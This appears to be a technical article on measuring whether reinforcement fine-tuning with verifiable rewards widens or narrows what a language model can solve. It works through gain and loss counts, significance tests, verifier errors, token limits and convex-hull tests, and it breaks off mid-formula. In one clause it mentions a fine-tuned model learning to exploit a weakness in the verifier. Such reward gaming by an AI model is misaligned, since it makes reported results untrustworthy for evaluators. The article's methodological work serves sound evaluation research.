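Different sampling settings can produce gains and losses without any training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sampling from Qwen3-4B-Base with power sampling, which shifts the draws toward answers that are already probable. On 500 mathematics problems, power sampling raised single-sample accuracy from 71.10% to 73.45%. With eight samples per problem, however, it solved 400 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling alone solved two problems and ordinary sampling alone solved ten, which a fine-tuning comparison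 would count as two gains and ten losses.

An answer that hits the token limit usually counts as a failure. On AIME 2024, ProRL's base model writes 16,363 tokens per answer on average and ProRL writes 7,786. A limit of 8,192 tokens would cut off many more of the base model's answers, so some questions would look newly solved only because ProRL's answers are shorter. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. To isolate this effect, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) splits each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the limit more often, being right more often once finished, and net reach, which is the gains minus the losses at eight attempts.

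The verifier also has to count correct answers from both models, even if their formats differ. ProRL's training included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, so it generally used the answer format that this benchmark's checker requires, but its base model often didn't. Asked for a palindrome, for example, the base model might write "k h g a g h k" where the checker required "khgaghk". Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and converted such answers before checking them. Otherwise, some of the base model's correct answers would have counted as failures, and ProRL would have appeared to gain successes on those questions.

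The sampling budget can greatly change the counts. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL solves every question at 256 samples and its base model solves 29%, so 71% of the questions count as expansion. At 4,096 samples the base model solves 90%, and expansion falls to 10%.

Recording the number of passes lets us estimate the counts at smaller budgets without new samples. For each question, let $a$ and $b$ be the unbiased pass@k estimates for the base and fine-tuned models. The two models' samples are independent, so the question adds $(1-a)b$ to the expected expansion count, $a(1-b)$ to shrinkage and $ab$ to preservation. Suppose the base model passes twice in 1,024 samples and the fine-tuned model passes every time. At $k = 256$, $a$ is 0.44, so the question adds 0.56 to expansion and 0.44 to preservation. A single run of 256 samples would count the whole question as either expansion or preservation,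 with nearly equal probability.

### The rates and what they leave out

Wu and colleagues build four rates on these counts. The table adds the plain ratio of gains to losses.

| Rate | Formula | ProRL-1.5B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support retention rate | $P/(P+S)$ | 2,388 / 2,563 = 0.932 |
| New discovery rate | $E/(P+E)$ | 48 / 2,436 = 0.020 |
| Harmonic mean of retention and discovery | $2PE/(P^2+2PE+ES)$ | 0.039 |
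| Net support change rate | $(E-S)/(P+E+S)$ | −127 / 2,611 = −0.049 |
| Gains per loss | $E/S$ | 48 / 175 = 0.27 |

The fine-tuned model still solves 93% of the questions its base model solved, and 2% of the questions it solves are ones the base model did not. It lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained. Comparing total coverage would show only the net fall from 2,563 solved questions to 2,436.

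Retention depends on how easy the questions are. If the base model solves a question nine times out of ten, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to fail it thousands of times in a row. The first version of ProRL retains 99.8% of its base model's successes on MATH500 but only 88.7% on the harder Minerva set. An unchanged copy of the base model would retain almost 100% on easy questions, so high retention alone isn't evidence of progress.

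The **discovery** rate can't exceed $1-c$ if the base model solves a share $c$ of the questions and fine-tuning loses none of them. The base model of AceReason-7B, another model trained with RLVR, solves every question in AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 at 8,192 samples, so the discovery rate on these benchmarks has to be zero, however good the training was.

Dividing the gains by the number of questions the base model failed, $E/(E+O)$, removes this ceiling and can change the conclusion. By this measure, ProRL-v2 did about equally well in mathematics, where it solved 9 of the 136 questions the base model failed (6.6%), and elsewhere, where it solved 39 of 705 (5.5%). Its discovery rate is about five times as high outside mathematics (3.6% compared with 0.7%), mainly because the base model failed more questions there.

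The ratio of losses to gains also depends on the mix of questions. ProRL-v2's base model solved about three times as many questions as it failed, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. The fine-tuned model had 3.6 losses per gain, but it lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the failed ones, which are similar rates. In mathematics alone it had 6.9 losses per gain, yet it lost only 4.4% of the solved questions and gained 6.6% of the failed ones. These percentages aren't perfectly comparable either, because many solved questions were too easy to lose and some failed ones may have been too hard to gain.

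The ratio of losses to gains also doesn't measure what share of the base model's successes was lost. AceReason-7B has 56 losses and 28 gains, or 2 losses per gain, while OLMo-2-1B has 104 losses and 83 gains, or 1.25. AceReason-7B looks worse by this measure, but it kept 98% of its base model's successes, while OLMo-2-1B kept only 88%.

The ratio is also unstable when counts are small, and undefined when there are no losses. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports 29 gains and 5 losses on 100 olympiad problems at 32 samples each, a ratio of 5.8. With three more losses the ratio would be 3.6, and with three fewer it would be 14.5.

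**Net change** can be zero even though the model solves different questions. On LiveBench-L, a set of 50 language questions, AceReason-7B and its base model each solve 12. Only 10 of these are the same, so two successes disappeared and two new ones appeared. The net change would also be zero if all 12 were the same. (Two questions in each direction could easily be chance.)

**The harmonic mean** of retention and discovery does not balance the two when discovery is low. It is then nearly twice the discovery rate and barely changes with retention. If ProRL-v2 had kept only half of its base model's successes at the same discovery rate, its score would have fallen from 0.039 to 0.038. The worse model can also score higher. Suppose the base model solves 100 questions. A model that loses 90 of them and gains 10 others scores 0.17, while a model that keeps all 100 and gains 5 scores 0.09.

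Pooling benchmarks also affects the rates. Wu and colleagues add up the counts over 13 benchmarks, which range from 30 questions to almost 700, so the largest ones dominate. For the first version of ProRL, pooled retention is 0.936, but the plain average of the 13 retention rates is 0.893. *Flat-RLVR* averages its percentages over benchmarks instead, so its figures aren't directly comparable with pooled ones. It's best to publish the four counts for each benchmark so that readers can compute any of these rates.

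### Keeping only the questions the base model fails

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to test only on questions the base model fails. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *MATH-Beyond*, from high-school competition problems.

They started with 53,682 problems from two public collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept only problems with integer answers, because automatic checkers make mistakes on more complicated answers. For example, some checkers mark "5, 3, 4" as wrong if the answer key lists the same solutions as "3, 4, 5". They also removed multiple-choice questions, questions containing Chinese characters and questions that refer to a figure, which left 34,515 problems.

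Next, they took a random sample of the problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve in 16 attempts. To catch wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, both stronger models, reached the listed answer within two attempts. After they removed problems that also appear in standard test sets, 184 remained.

Finally, they drew 1,024 answers to each problem from 21 models, 11 of which they class as base models. At least one of the 21 models failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 base models failed on 41 of these. (The 41 include at least one duplicate, because one problem appears twice among the ten that the paper prints as examples, with difficulty ratings of 6.0 and 4.5.) Each model also has its own list of failed problems, and the list for ProRL's base model has 115.

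The expansion rate, $E/(E+O)$ above, is the share of problems on the base model's list that the fine-tuned model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. ProRL-v2 solves 11 of the 115, or 9.6%.

### Losses that the expansion rate leaves out

The base model has no successes on its own list, so the fine-tuned model has none to lose. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore call shrinkage "not applicable" on their benchmark. A fine-tuned model could lose half of its base model's successes elsewhere and still have a good expansion rate.

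The losses can still be worked out if the total number of questions each model solves is known:

$$S = E - (\text{solved by the fine-tuned model} - \text{solved by the base model})$$

Of the 181 problems, ProRL's base model solves 66 and ProRL-v2 solves 39. ProRL-v2 gained 11 problems, so it must have lost 38, more than half of the base model's successes. Skywork-OR1-7B has the highest expansion rate of the four RL models tested, solving 21 of the 99 problems its base model fails. But it solves 78 problems overall and its base model solves 82, so it lost 25.

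*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts how many of the base model's failures its trained model solves at 256 samples. It also reports how many problems each model leaves unsolved, so the same calculation gives the number of lost successes.

ProRL-v2 lost 58% of its base model's successes on the MATH-Beyond problems, but only 6.8% in Wu and colleagues' counts. The MATH-Beyond problems are much harder, so many of the base model's successes there were probably on problems it rarely solves. A second run of the base model could miss some of those too.

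### Why an untrained model can appear to expand

The same kind of luck affects the list of failures. A question ends up on the list partly because it is hard and partly because the base model was unlucky in that run. Suppose the base model solves each question in a group once in 1,024 attempts on average. In a run of 1,024 samples per question, it will never solve about 37% of them, and these go on the list. If we run the same model again without fine-tuning it, it will solve about 63% of those listed questions, which looks like a large expansion.

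This is regression to the mean. A group selected for bad results tends to do better the next time because the bad luck doesn't repeat. The effect is larger when more questions have a success probability near $1/n$, since much easier questions rarely get onto the list and much harder ones rarely leave it.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan et al., 2026) measured the effect by running an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 60 AIME problems, with 128 samples per problem. The model failed on 25 problems in the first run and solved 7 of these in the second, for an expansion rate of 28%. Across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 such runs, the rate was 17.6%. These figures don't carry over to MATH-Beyond, which has different problems and eight times as many samples, but they show that the rate for an unchanged model can be well above zero.

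The simplest remedy is to use the first run only to choose the questions, then draw fresh samples from *both* models and fill in all four cells of the table. The base model's bad luck in the first run then can't favour the fine-tuned model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to run the base model again before training, and expect it to solve almost nothing. If it solves some questions, a fine-tuned model's expansion rate has to be compared with the share it solves instead of with zero.

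Fresh samples still can't reveal losses on questions that the selection excluded, so a complete comparison also needs questions that the base model can solve. Xu and colleagues looked for gains on the 60 AIME problems and for losses mainly on a separate set of 1,163 problems, all of which the base model could solve.

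## Telling real change from sampling and grading errors

A question can move between the four cells of the table even if fine-tuning didn't change the model's chance of solving it. Rare successes appear in some runs and not in others, and a verifier can reject one model's correct answers or accept another's wrong ones.

### What zero successes show

A model that passes a question with probability $s$ per sample fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-s)^n$. Zero successes never prove that $s$ is zero, but they do make large values implausible. Setting the probability of such a run equal to a small $\alpha$ and solving for $s$ gives an upper bound:

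$$(1-s)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the upper bound on the success rate after $n$ attempts with no successes is close to $3/n$. The bound is 0.0116 for 256 samples and 0.00037 for 8,192. A base model that fails a question in all 256 attempts may therefore still solve it as often as once in 86 attempts. Ruling out success rates above one in a million takes about three million attempts with no successes.

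The bound holds for a single question chosen in advance, but people don't usually use it that way. Suppose 1,000 questions each have $s = 0.0004$, just above the bound for 8,192 samples. Sampling each question 8,192 times will miss about 38 of them, and the bound will be wrong for all 38. Dividing $\alpha$ by 1,547 makes the bound cover all 1,547 mathematics questions in the ProRL comparison by Wu and colleagues at once, but raises it to 0.0013.

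A single success by the fine-tuned model is also weak evidence. If both models have the same $s$ and the same budget, each success is equally likely to come from either, so the probability that all $c$ successes come from the fine-tuned model is $2^{-c}$, which is 50% for one success and 3% for five. If the question was chosen from 48 candidates because it showed the largest difference, about ten successes against none would be convincing.

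### Two runs of the same model

An unchanged model's support can appear to shrink as well as expand. Suppose 100 questions each have $s = 1/n$, so that a run of $n$ samples misses each one 37% of the time. If the same model is run twice, each question has a 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23 probability of looking like expansion and the same probability of looking like shrinkage. On average, the table will contain 23 gains, 23 losses, 40 preserved questions and 14 that neither run solves, giving a retention rate of 63%.

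If $s$ is ten times higher, this spurious turnover practically disappears. If $s$ is ten times lower, its probability is still 0.09 in each direction.

The control is to sample the base model again and fill in the same table, comparing the two base runs. If the fine-tuned model's gains are close to the gains in this control, chance is enough to explain them.

One can also estimate the control from a single run of $2n$ samples. If a question has $c$ passes, a random split puts all of them in the second half with probability about $2^{-c}$. Summing this probability over all questions with at least one pass gives the expected number of spurious gains, and the expected number of spurious losses is the same. With 40 questions that passed once, 20 that passed twice and 10 that passed three times, the estimate is about 26 gains and 26 losses.

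Subtracting the control's gains from the real ones can remove too much, because the real comparison can contain less noise than the control. If fine-tuning turns a rare success into a reliable one, the fine-tuned model no longer misses that question by chance. Drawing more samples for the apparent gains is a useful second check. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang retested the base models on 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved in eight attempts. With 56 more attempts, the base models solved 87 of them.

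### A test of gains against losses

For an unchanged model, every question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, whatever its success rate. The number of gains among the changed questions then behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. McNemar's test for paired data uses this fact:

$$z = \frac{E-S}{\sqrt{E+S}}$$

Chance alone produces a $z$ beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The formula excludes preserved questions and questions that neither model solves. The table applies the test to the counts that Wu and colleagues published. The $z$ values are not from their paper.

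| Fine-tuned model | Gains | Losses | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | −8.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | −5.7 |
| AceReason-7B | 28 | 56 | −3.1 |
| AceReason-14B | 8 | 23 | −2.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 83 | 104 | −1.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 16 | 23 | −1.1 |

Chance can't plausibly explain ProRL's losses. But 39 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 23 about one time in three, so the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is compatible with no net loss. Losses outnumber gains in every row, as Wu and colleagues say, but the last two rows add little evidence of a general pattern.

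The test assumes the questions are independent, but benchmarks often include variants of the same problem, and fine-tuning is likely to affect these together. If the questions changed in identical groups of four, the correct $z$ would be half as large. ProRL's would still be large, at −4.3, but AceReason-14B's would shrink to −1.3.

$z$ can be near zero even when the model has changed, since 40 real gains and 40 real losses also give zero. One can detect this kind of change by comparing the total number of changed questions with the total in the base-against-base control. The test also covers only one fine-tuned model. Another training run with the same recipe might lose different questions, and only repeating the training would show that.

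### When pass@k curves really cross

Much of the dispute over RLVR rests on plots in which the fine-tuned model leads at small $k$ and the base model leads at large $k$. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined when such a crossing is more than noise. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two curves on the same questions:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

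A crossover requires $D$ to be positive at some budget and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish this, because the estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples and tend to be wrong together. Chen Yang's procedure tests the whole curve at once:

1. For each question and each $k$, compute the difference between the two models' unbiased pass@k estimates. The average over questions is the estimate of $D(k)$.
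2. Give each question a random weight from a normal distribution, and use the same weight at every $k$. Add up the questions' weighted deviations from the average. This simulates how far the whole curve could be off.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times and find the width of a band that would contain the entire curve 95% of the time.
4. Accept a crossover only if the band lies wholly above zero at some $k$ and wholly below zero at a larger one.

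At the largest budget, $k = n$, the estimate of $D$ is the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of questions. McNemar's test therefore applies only to the last point of this curve.

Chen Yang applied the procedure to nine public RLVR models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model met the criterion, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing nine models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between $k = 25$ and $k = 74$, but three of the crossings failed the test.

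A second comparison used 1,060 competition problems, 128 samples per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. DeepScaleR-1.5B is an RLVR model with the same base model as ProRL.

| Model | $D(1)$ | $D(128)$ | Crossover | First budget with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | supported | between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | supported | between 12 and 63 |
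| AceReason-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | not supported | – |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | not supported | – |

AceReason-7B's figures imply 22 gains and 14 losses, whereas Wu and colleagues counted 28 gains and 56 losses. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues used different questions and up to 8,192 samples per question.

A crossing that fails the test may still be real. Chen Yang simulated ProRL's comparison at 16,000 tokens, with 1,000 questions and 256 samples each, and found that the test for a loss at any budget would detect one only 21% of the time. Adding questions helps much more than adding samples per question, because extra samples make each question's result more precise but don't reduce the differences between questions. For DeepScaleR at the same token limit and a strict significance level, the test would detect the loss 88% of the time with about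 a million answers spread over 4,000 questions, but only 49% of the time with the same number spread over 1,000.

### Why equally hard questions diverge

One common explanation of crossovers is that RLVR raises the success rate on easier questions and lowers it on harder ones. The success rate after training, $q$, would then be a function of the base model's success rate, $p$.

Chen Yang's counts contradict this. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, since splitting ProRL's attempts at the first problem into halves gives 53 and 52 successes out of 64. Chen Yang therefore describes RLVR with a Markov kernel $H(q \mid p)$, which gives the distribution of new success rates $q$ across questions with the same old success rate $p$.

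The spread of success rates across questions matters because pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on questions with a success rate near zero. Suppose the base model solves two questions 5% of the time each, and fine-tuning changes these rates to 20% and 0%. The average success rate doubles, but pass@128 falls from almost 1 to 0.5. If both rates had risen to 10%, pass@128 would have stayed near 1.

The paper also offers a reason for the divergence. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and training sharpens its distribution by squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them. If the other 90% belongs to a single wrong answer, the right answer's probability falls to 1.2%. If that 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, the right answer's probability rises to 53%.

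DeepScaleR and ProRL each no longer solved 33 of the 1,060 problems, or 3.1%. On these problems, more than half of each model's answers were the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. On nine of the problems that ProRL failed most persistently, giving it the first 128 tokens of a correct solution by the base model never helped, and giving it 4,096 tokens led to a correct answer only 17% of the time.

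Chen Yang stresses that the crossover disappears when these lost problems are left out. That is partly a matter of arithmetic, because $D(128)$ can't be negative without losses. The crossovers remained in a more informative check, which left out the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, selected without regard to the fine-tuned model's results.

Some of the 33 losses are probably due to chance. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, DeepScaleR never solved 16 and ProRL never solved 12. An unchanged model with a success rate of 1/128 on each problem would miss about 10. In an earlier comparison, ProRL had lost 22 problems. Chen Yang increased the total to 4,352 samples per problem, and ProRL then solved nine of the 22 at least once. But chance can't account for the loss of a problem that the base model solved 14 times in 128 attempts, since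 a model with that success rate would fail all 128 attempts less than once in a million runs.

To look at larger sampling budgets, Chen Yang trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and compared them with that base model on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples on the hard ones. Four models trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$. At 4,096 samples they were 10 to 17 problems behind, but each of these deficits is small enough to be noise. A model trained on example solutions was 24 problems ahead at the same budget, and its lead is statistically clear.

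A statistical model fitted to the first 256 samples had predicted that the model trained on examples would do slightly worse. With 256 samples, success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 both usually produce zero successes. With 4,096 samples, a rate of 0.001 produces at least one success 98% of the time, while a rate of 0.00001 does so only 4% of the time. Testing a claim about a large sampling budget therefore requires drawing that many samples.

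### False acceptances at large budgets

More samples reduce the noise from rare successes but give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 10,000. On a question the model can never solve, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 2.5% with 256 samples and 56% with 8,192.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a related bound for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random. False acceptances lower the system's success rate by at most the number of samples times the average false-acceptance rate. A verifier's flaws can therefore go unnoticed in a small trial but cause failures in a large one.

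False acceptances matter most on questions the model rarely answers correctly, which are the ones that decide whether support has grown or shrunk. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, but about half are wrong when it is right 1% of the time. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems and judged 28% to be false acceptances if the problem had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Rechecks of the hardest group by two language models flagged only 24% and 13%, so an automatic recheck can miss many errors.

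*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Minerva models, estimated that about 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct final answers on a benchmark of competition problems came with faulty reasoning. The estimate was 30% for problems where majority voting failed and only one of 256 samples had the correct answer.

False acceptances usually favour the base model because its wrong answers are more varied. In Chen Yang's training runs, the base model gave 18.2 distinct answers per question on average, while the GRPO models gave 4.0 to 4.4. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random in 5% of its 8,192 attempts has a 34% chance of guessing the right number at least once. The base model then appears to have solved a question it only guessed, which creates false losses for the fine-tuned model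 and hides its real gains. The bias can go the other way if RLVR has trained the fine-tuned model to exploit a weakness in the verifier.

The best check is to read the accepted answers on questions with only a few passes. There aren't many of these answers, and they decide the result. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, graded the reasoning behind correct answers by hand, grouped the results by pass@1 and counted wrong answer keys separately. It also helps to recompute the table, counting a question as solved only if it has at least two or three passes. If most of the losses disappear, they depended on isolated passes, which may be lucky guesses or real but rare solutions.

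### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before that answer, are correct.

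One experiment compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up with the trained model as $k$ grows and sometimes overtakes it. On CoT-pass@k, DAPO-32B stays ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. Its advantage is less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it shows no improvement on Minerva's test set, which includes many physics problems.

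This result supports the view that the base model guesses the answers to some problems it appears able to solve, but it depends on another fallible verifier. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They had it judge each solution several times and reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. They also checked some of its judgements on difficult problems by hand.

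Repeated verdicts on the same solution aren't independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, so voting can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge tends to reject the base model's short solutions because they skip steps, CoT-pass@k will overstate the trained model's advantage. To detect this, people who don't know which model wrote each solution can grade samples from both models, including those the judge rejected. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems, and the smallest gap that passes an exact McNemar's test is six problems, all in one direction.

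### Answer formats

Format errors usually count against the base model and create false gains, as with the palindromes that had spaces between their letters. For Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues' program looks for an answer between the tags that the benchmark specifies, then inside a box command, and finally in the text after the model's reasoning. For prime factorizations, it turns "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" into "3 × 11 × 17" and writes out powers as repeated multiplication. For other tasks, it converts fractions, square roots and scientific notation.

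Lenient answer processing can give a model too much credit. In one planning task, if the model gives a list where the verifier expects a single value, the program keeps the first item, so a model that lists several options may pass because the first happens to be right. For dice puzzles, the base model's answers are also converted differently from ProRL's.

To see how much this matters, researchers can grade all answers from both models twice, once with strict and once with generous processing, and publish both tables. They can also report the share of each model's answers from which the program can't extract anything. If that share is much higher for the base model, someone should read a sample of the failures.

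### Answers cut off at the token limit

To measure how much a token limit favours the model that finishes sooner, Chen Yang ran DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 questions with three different limits:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | no crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible crossing, not supported |
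| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | supported crossover |

The short limit hid losses that appeared when the base model could finish its answers. A short limit can also bias the comparison in the base model's favor. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off half of the base model's answers and 61% to 82% of the answers from two RLVR models. Both RLVR models then scored below the base model at every budget tested, although they had been ahead at $k = 1$ with an 8,000-token limit.

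Reporting the share of cut-off answers for both models reveals the problem, and rerunning the affected questions with a higher length limit shows whether it changes the result. If rerunning them is too expensive, one can calculate how many of the cut-off answers would have to be correct to overturn the conclusion.

### Contamination

Test questions can leak into the pre-training data or the fine-tuning data, with opposite effects. If they were in the pre-training data, the base model may recall answers that it can't derive. This leaves fewer questions for the model to newly solve after fine-tuning, and if fine-tuning disrupts the recall, the lost answers look like shrinkage. If the questions were in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model may memorize the answers, which looks like expansion.

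New questions are the best protection against contamination. Wen and colleagues give most weight to AIME 2025 because it was held after the base model's training data ended. The fine-tuning data is often more recent, so it needs the same check. Chen Yang's 1,060 problems exclude everything in DeepScaleR's training set, but they come from collections published in 2024 or earlier, so some may be in the base models' training data. If the gains or losses are concentrated in older questions, contamination is a likely cause.

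### Temperature and top-p

Using the same sampling settings for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chen Yang, like Wu and colleagues, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If a model has two possible next tokens, these settings remove the less likely one whenever its original probability is below about 15%. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of an unusual first step from 20% to 10%. The base model then takes this step in 9% of its samples and the fine-tuned model never does, so every question that requires it counts as lost.

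In this example, the settings exaggerate shrinkage. They can also hide it if they remove rare but correct steps from the base model's samples too. Rerunning the lost and gained questions at a top-p of 1.0 shows which changes come from the cutoff. Evaluators can also find the best temperature for each model at the intended budget on a separate set of questions, then compare the models at a shared temperature and at each model's best temperature. A gain or loss that appears in only one of these comparisons depends on the sampler as well as the model.

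## Projecting samples into a latent space and testing the convex hull

A convex hull test encodes both models' outputs as points and checks whether the fine-tuned model's points lie inside the region that the base model's points enclose. The test doesn't need probabilities or a verifier, so it also works for open-ended text with no correct answer.

The test has no standard definition, and no published study seems to apply hull coverage directly to samples from a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Steering Language Generation* (O'Neill, Ting and colleagues, 2023) takes the first step of such a test by encoding real texts and texts from a fine-tuned Falcon-7B with the same encoder. It then compares the two sets of vectors, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. The procedure below combines techniques that people have used for other purposes.

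### The procedure

1. Draw 2,000 outputs from each model, with the same prompts and sampling settings. Split each set at random into two halves.
2. Encode all the outputs with a single frozen encoder, so that each becomes a vector.
3. Fit a linear projection, such as principal component analysis, on all 2,000 base samples. Keep a few components and apply the same projection to every vector.
4. Use the first half of the base samples to define the hull. Test the fine-tuned samples against it, and also the second half of the base samples, which serves as the control.
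5. Report the share of fine-tuned samples outside the hull next to the control's share.
6. Swap the models to look for shrinkage. The first half of the fine-tuned samples now defines the hull, and the second half is the control for the base samples.

A point $z$ lies in the hull of the base samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if some weighted average of the samples reproduces it exactly:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i = z, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \geq 0$$

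Suppose there are three base samples, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside their convex hull, with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The point (3, 2) would need weights of 0.75 and 0.5 on the last two samples, which leaves −0.25 for the first, so it is outside. If negative weights were allowed, every point in the plane would count as inside.

Finding such weights is a linear programming problem with nothing to optimize, because any solution will do. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that this check takes polynomial time, whereas finding the faces of the hull is much harder. The membership test doesn't need the faces, so it avoids computing the whole hull, which takes time that grows like $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, that is $10^{15}$.

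Hull coverage compares the two regions instead of the individual points. If $H_q$ is the hull of the base samples and $H_\pi$ the hull of the fine-tuned samples, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(H_q \cap H_\pi)}{\mathrm{Vol}(H_q)}$$

We can estimate the share of the base hull $H_q$ that also lies in $H_\pi$ by drawing random points from a box around $H_q$, keeping those inside $H_q$, and computing the fraction that are also inside $H_\pi$. This works in a few dimensions. In ten dimensions, even a ball fills only 0.25% of its bounding box, so nearly all the points are discarded.

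The formula uses the overlap between the hulls because a plain ratio of their volumes doesn't measure whether they cover the same region. If the base samples range from 0 to 10 on a single axis and the fine-tuned samples from 5 to 15, the two hulls have the same length, so the ratio is 1, but coverage is only 50%. The ratio would still be 1 if the two ranges didn't overlap.

Rescaling or rotating the axes changes neither hull membership nor hull coverage. This is an advantage over a density threshold, which depends on the units. But the choice of principal components does depend on scale, so any rescaling has to happen before step 3 and be the same for both models.

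### What a point outside the hull shows

If a point is outside the hull, some direction separates it from the samples. In the example, adding the two coordinates gives 5 for the point (3, 2) and at most 4 for any base sample. So for any fine-tuned output outside the hull, some linear combination of features is higher than in every base sample drawn. That combination may or may not correspond to something a person would recognize.

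If a point lies outside the convex hull after a linear projection $P$, it was also outside the hull in the encoder's full space. This is because any point $z$ inside the full hull is a convex combination $z = \sum w_i x_i$ of the points $x_i$ that define the hull. Then $Pz = \sum w_i Px_i$ with the same weights, so $Pz$ is inside the projected hull. However, a point outside the full hull can also land inside the projected hull, so the test can miss points after projection.

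However, when a point is outside the hull, its projection can still be inside the projected hull. If the three base samples have a third coordinate of 0, the point (1, 1, 5) is outside their hull, but dropping the third coordinate puts it inside the triangle. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes between points outside the hull but within the subspace containing the data, and points outside that subspace. A projection fitted on base samples discards the directions in which those samples hardly vary, so it is likely to miss points outside the subspace.

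A simple remedy is to measure the distance between each vector and its reconstruction from the retained components. If 1% of the control samples but 20% of the fine-tuned samples exceed a given distance, the fine-tuned model is varying in directions the base model barely uses, even if every projected point is inside the hull.

t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing embeddings in the plane, are non-linear, so the argument about weights fails for them. A point can look inside when it is outside, and also outside when it is inside. t-SNE also positions all the points jointly, so adding the fine-tuned samples moves the base samples.

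Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested eight dimensionality reduction methods, including t-SNE but not UMAP, on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is inside the hull of the others, but none of the eight pictures preserved this property. A linear projection would do no better on this test. An eight-dimensional cube has 256 corners, and its projection onto a plane is a polygon with at most 16, so at least 240 of the cube's corners do not become corners of the polygon. The advantage of a linear projection is that any point outside the hull after projection is also outside it in the original space.

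Even when the test correctly places a sample outside the hull, that result applies only to the hull of the base samples drawn. The base model's next sample may also fall outside it, and almost certainly will if the latent space has many dimensions.

### Efron's identity and the number of dimensions

The expected share of fresh base samples outside the hull follows from a short argument. Draw $N+1$ samples from the same model. The last one is outside the hull of the other $N$ exactly when it is a vertex (a corner) of the hull of all $N+1$. Since the order of the samples is arbitrary, each is equally likely to be a vertex, and the probability is

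$$\Pr(\text{fresh sample outside}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{N+1}]}{N+1}$$

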